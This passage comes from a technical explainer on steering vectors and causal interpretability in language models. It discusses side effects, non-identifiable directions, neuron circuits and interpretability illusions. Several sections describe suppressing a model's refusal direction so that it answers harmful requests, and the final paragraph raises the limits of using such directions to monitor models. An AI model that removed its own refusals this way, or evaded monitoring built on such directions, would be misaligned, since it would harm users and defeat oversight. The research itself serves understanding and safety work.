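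Suppressing refusals had a more consistent effect on flattery and attempts to retain the user, both of which got worse, than on toxicity or morality. The refusal direction may also govern a more general reluctance to go along with what a prompt invites, in which case several behaviours would share one direction. The benchmark cannot confirm this. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that unrelated behaviours share neurons.

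The results also don't include response curves. For each method, the researchers searched over layers and strengths and kept the combination that worked best on validation data. A direction with severe side effects at the chosen strength might have had mild ones at half that strength.

### Ways to reduce side effects

The reasoning scores stayed stable partly because Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and set a limit of 0.1 on its average. Without this filter, steering changed refusals and hallucinations more effectively, but the side effects often more than doubled.

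Another method steers the model only on relevant prompts. A gate compares the prompt's activation with a vector for that kind of prompt and applies the intervention only if their cosine similarity is high enough. This suppressed refusals as much as unfiltered steering did, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the gate applied the intervention too often.

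A gate prevents side effects only on prompts where it stays closed. When it opens, steering can still change other behaviours through any overlap or shared use. When gated steering was used to discourage Llama from contradicting the supplied text, the model still became more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements. Low entanglement with a gate may therefore mean that the prompts are easy to tell apart, even if the behaviours are hard to separate.

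Braun and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual tokens, skipping the push whenever the activation already lay further along the direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the intended property.

A good prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt moved the average sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar change. Movement along an overlapping direction is proportional to the strength, so the combination should cut this movement, which is one source of side effects, to about a third. The prompt may have side effects of its own, and above a strength of 1 the combination damaged some summaries more than steering alone did.

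K-Steering, a method for controlling several attributes at once, replaces fixed vectors with a nonlinear classifier trained to recognise all the attributes in an activation. While the model runs, the method moves each activation in the direction that most increases the classifier's scores for the wanted attributes and lowers its scores for the unwanted ones. The earlier example with a cosine of 0.6 shows what this involves. If the scores were simply u·h and v·h, the method would move the activation along

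u − v

Each unit of strength would raise the position along u by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lower the position along v by the same amount. Penalising an attribute therefore lowers it rather than keeping it constant. To keep it constant, the method would have to subtract only 0.6v, which gives u′ again.

With a nonlinear classifier, the direction can change from one activation to the next. This should help where concepts follow curves, or where two attributes overlap only in some contexts. It cannot separate two uses of the same direction, because any movement along that direction affects both. The classifier's scores are a poor measure of success, since an activation can score well without changing what the model writes. Outside judges need to score the text for every attribute, including those the operator meant to leave unchanged.

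Shared use calls for an intervention further along the route to the behaviour. Causal mediation analysis can help to find one, by measuring the indirect effect of each attention head on every behaviour of interest. Steering then acts only on selected heads instead of the whole residual stream. Suppose a developer wants to make a model more frank without making it ruder, and three heads have these indirect effects:

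| Head | Effect on frankness | Effect on rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Head A would rank first by its effect on frankness alone, but it changes rudeness almost as much. Head B controls frankness nearly as well, with about a tenth of the side effect. Choosing a few heads therefore reduces entanglement only if the researcher also measures the unwanted behaviour. Measuring one head at a time can mislead because other heads may compensate for the change, so the researcher has to steer the selected heads together and test both behaviours again.

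## Can different internal changes produce the same output?

Interventions on a network tend to be many-to-one, meaning that different internal changes can produce the same output. For example, there are often many vectors that make a model more polite, so finding one of them is not enough to conclude that it is the model's politeness direction.

### What a readout ignores

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the log-odds of a polite answer are h₁ + h₂. The readout is then W = (1, 1), and it ignores the vector n = (1, −1), since Wn = 1 − 1 = 0. Adding any multiple of n to a steering vector v leaves the effect unchanged:

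W(v + cn) = Wv + cWn = Wv

| Steering vector | Change in log-odds | Length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2.0 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 3.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2.0 |

The first and last vectors are at right angles, yet they have the same effect. Testing more prompts or steering strengths would not distinguish them, because the change in output is always αWv. Output data can therefore determine Wv but not v. An experimenter could choose the shortest vector, here (1, 1), but the model may not use that one.

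The number of ignored directions depends on how much of the output the experimenter measures. The log-odds between two answers are a single number, so a linear readout of them from 4,096 dimensions ignores 4,095 directions. A readout of all the token scores ignores far fewer. In the smallest GPT-2, the final readout is nearly insensitive to only about a dozen directions, which the entropy neurons use. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect on politeness but lead to different text.

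*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the argument to steering in the middle of a network. It approximates all the later layers by the Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which each token score changes with each number in the activation. If Jn = 0, then the steering vectors v and v + n have the same effect, at least for small steering strengths. But J differs between prompts, so a vector n that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof does not establish that any single n satisfies Jn = 0 for every prompt.

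Their experiments are less convincing than the linear argument. They made steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added them at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. When they also added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector, classifiers scored the replies almost the same, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the random vector had a length of only 1, and a vector that small may have little effect in any direction.

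When Venkatesh and Kurapath used random vectors as long as v, the token scores changed by an extra 54 to 105 per cent of the change that v itself had caused. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more, but a replacement both removes v and adds the random vector. If these two effects are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the combined change. For formality in Llama, the separate changes were 119 and 64, which gives √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured change was 137. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the network ignores the orthogonal vectors.

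They also estimate how much of the activation space the model ignores. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. They treat the other directions as having no effect. However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions in any model. A direction along which activations rarely vary may also still change the output strongly if someone shifts the activations along it.

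A comparison of two ways to build the vector supports the claim better. One method used a difference of averages, and the other used the main direction of variation. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that both failed to change the trait would also produce similar scores, so interpreting this result requires knowing the size of each vector's own effect.

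### Hundreds of vectors that write code

In 2024, an experimenter searched for different vectors with the same effect in Qwen1.5 1.8B, a small chat model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The starting vector had length 7 and made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. For example, the steered model wrote the outline of a Python class called "Bomb" when asked how to build a bomb.

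The experimenter then trained a second vector to reproduce the average activation that the first one caused at layer 16, removing any part that lay along an earlier vector after each training step. Repeating this gave 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before new ones shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually Python but occasionally another language such as JavaScript. Many later ones produced ordinary refusals.

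One explanation is that the model stores several copies of common concepts so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else it has to represent. The experimenter doubted that it would need 800 copies. This explanation also predicts more vectors for common concepts than for rare ones, but a rare one, answering as an alien species, also seemed to have about 800.

Another possibility is that all the vectors share a small part of one true code direction. If the vectors are orthogonal and cᵢ is the cosine of each with that direction, then

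c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ 1

If 800 vectors all had the same cosine with the code direction, that cosine could therefore be at most about 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 long, so each could move the activation 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, of length 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to do the same. This would explain why the new vectors had to be so long, and why they stopped working when the experimenter shortened them to length 7.

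The shared component alone does not explain the results for averaged vectors. Averaging 20 such vectors partly cancels their unrelated parts, but the average should still move the activation by 0.7 along the shared direction. Steering with it nevertheless produced an ordinary refusal. The average has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5, and when the experimenter scaled such averages back up, they produced code again. The vector's total length therefore evidently matters too. The flat regions that Janiak and colleagues found could produce this pattern, because a short vector might not move the activation out of its region.

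The vectors could also be artificial inputs that exploit the network in ways ordinary text never does. Their unusual length fits this explanation, although they also worked on prompts other than the one used in the search. A follow-up experiment confirmed that they lead to closely aligned activations at layer 16, while random vectors do not. Since the search optimised for this alignment, the result does little to explain why so many solutions exist.

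### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Experiments on groups of neurons raise the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3 32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

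The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group would work. Yavuz investigated these questions using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all.

Each question required two steps. To answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz gave the model only the first step (who is the main character?), recorded the values of the 12 chosen neurons, and copied them into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if "Simba" then scored higher than "Scar". The margin in the table is the difference between those two scores before the intervention.

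| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by 12 chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Margin removed, values from the question's own first step | 152% | 189% | 182% |
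| Margin removed, values from a different two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |

Flipping an answer rarely required changing all 12 neurons, and on some questions changing one was enough. As more neurons changed, the margin fell gradually, with no jump at a particular number. In many cases, two sets of neurons with no overlap could each flip the answer.

Whether such alternatives exist depends partly on how close the answer was to flipping. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.2, any five neurons will flip the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The group would look indispensable in the second case, although the neurons behave identically in both. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping sets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with margins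 below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

The random-neuron control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, but not whether their particular values on this question matter. The stricter control in the bottom row of the table copies in values from a different question, where the intermediate answer might be France. This removed about half as much of the margin as the intended values did, so a good part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

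This kind of control changed the conclusion of another experiment. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero in Qwen3 0.6B lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, like the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

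This evidence comes from small models and only a few questions. Yavuz also searched for alternatives only within the 12 chosen neurons, so the results cannot rule out other successful sets that include neurons outside those 12, even for the questions where all the successful sets found overlapped.

### Causes that hide one another

In the neuron experiments, several changes could each flip an answer. A related difficulty arises when a behaviour already has several sufficient causes in the unmodified model. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so removing one throw at a time would identify neither as a cause.

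Two neurons can mask each other's effects in the same way. Suppose their values, a₁ and a₂, are both 1 on a prompt, and the log-odds of a behaviour are 10(a₁ + a₂) − 5.

| Neurons left active | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | above 0.999 |
| One | 5 | 0.993 |
| Neither | −5 | 0.007 |

Ablating either neuron alone lowers the probability by less than 0.01, but ablating both nearly eliminates the behaviour. The log-odds would show each neuron's effect, because each ablation lowers them by 10. They would not show it if both neurons fed into an intermediate variable that had already levelled off.

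Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's hits nothing. Similarly, a backup attention head contributes little while the main heads are present. Preemption is easier to detect because an experimenter can ablate the components already found and look for new ones. With overdetermination, the experimenter may not find a first component to ablate. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, because 40 neurons have more than a trillion subsets.

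Mueller therefore recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In the example, on a prompt where both neurons are at 0, setting either to 1 raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.993, so this test finds both neurons.

It isn't clear how often overdetermination occurs in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that causes usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Yavuz's later results broadly fit this. In the two-step questions, the effects of neuron subsets were roughly proportional to the sum of the single-neuron effects, though on average about 20 per cent smaller than that sum. This mild levelling off would not completely hide a neuron's effect.

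### A pathway that is normally inactive

Changing one direction inside a component can also make a model behave as if a variable had changed, when the model does not ordinarily use that direction for the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this problem in subspace patching, where an experimenter copies only the position along a chosen direction from one prompt to another. If v has length 1, patching prompt B with a value from prompt A gives

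h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

A toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third seems to pass x to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in a value from a run with input 5. Patching only the third number changes the hidden state to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. The experimenter could instead patch along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs differ in the first number, so this patch changes both the first and the second. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1), although the third number still has its old value.

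To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 Small and the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. They used optimisation to find the direction that best made the model act as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows the average reduction in the score gap between the right and wrong names. A figure above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

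| What they patched | Multi-layer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by optimisation | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect | 14% | 128% |

In the multi-layer perceptron, patching a single direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole activation, which is a warning sign. The hidden layer has 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect. Most of the patch's success depended on combining one of these directions with a normally inactive one. In the residual stream, removing the part of the patched direction that has no effect made little difference to the result.

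Makelov and colleagues call the first result an interpretability illusion. They also argue that it could explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the model does not seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They object that the proposed test also rules out the third number in the toy network, which was supposed to be the genuine direction. They calculate that removing the part with no effect leaves only 20 per cent of the patch's effect.

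That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Patching along a direction normally involves scaling it to length 1, which restores the full effect. Makelov and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the objection. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network's output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The toy network therefore cannot be used to determine whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer would make the two directions swap roles.

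The objection about effect size is stronger. Patching the perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half the gap is significant. The average gap is 3.5, and cutting it by 47 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect but too small to change most answers.

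Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall that fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and nobody tested it on other facts. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have located a fact, but it does not weaken the case that an effective direction may have no special role in the model.

The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 stores the names' positions. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and again found the information mainly in the residual stream. They regard the perceptron result as a fact about the network's geometry, because natural activations often vary in directions that have no effect on later layers. The groups still disagree about whether changing the output in the intended way is enough for a direction to count as a representation.

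### From control to representation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a steering vector is a way to control a behaviour if the behaviour varies with the vector's strength. They argue that this is not enough to show that the model represents a concept such as honesty along that vector, which would mean that the model uses it as an internal variable when nobody is steering. The vector might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit a shortcut.

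In a review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" were interpreted, and some researchers may use these loosely, so it does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

In the opening example, suppose the model's natural activations are always of the form (x, 0), where x rises with the politeness of the text. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) give identical control, but the model uses only the first number to distinguish polite text from rude. Finding this out requires recording the activations, because the output is the same for both vectors. The experimenter who found the code-writing vectors proposed checking them in the same way, by having the model write code without steering and looking for the vectors in its activations.

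Natural variation is not sufficient either, since the misleading direction in the toy network both varies with the input and changes the output. Several further tests would strengthen a claim of representation:

- Patching in values from other natural prompts should change the behaviour by about as much as the concept differs between them. Extreme values show only what the network can do.
- The effect should survive after the experimenter removes any part of the direction that later layers ignore.
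- Replacing the natural value should alter the behaviour on prompts where the concept matters, and values from prompts that match in everything else should not.
- The direction should work on new kinds of prompt and have the other consequences that the concept implies. If it represents the harmfulness of a request, changing it should affect the model's description of the request as well as its decision to refuse.

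Joshi and colleagues likewise ask for transfer to new data, specific effects, and interventions that combine as the concept would predict. But they consider claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt if something inside it had been different (counterfactual claims) largely unverifiable without additional supervision. This seems too strong when the change to the activations is specified, because an experimenter can rerun the prompt with that change and the same random seed. Mueller, a co-author, had already pointed out that such counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. The difficulty is knowing which change to the activations amounts to the model having judged the request harmless.

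A developer who only wants to reduce refusals may not need to know this. It matters more to someone who uses the same direction to monitor a model, because adding a vector can control a behaviour even though the model's activation along that vector may stay near zero when it produces the behaviour by itself.
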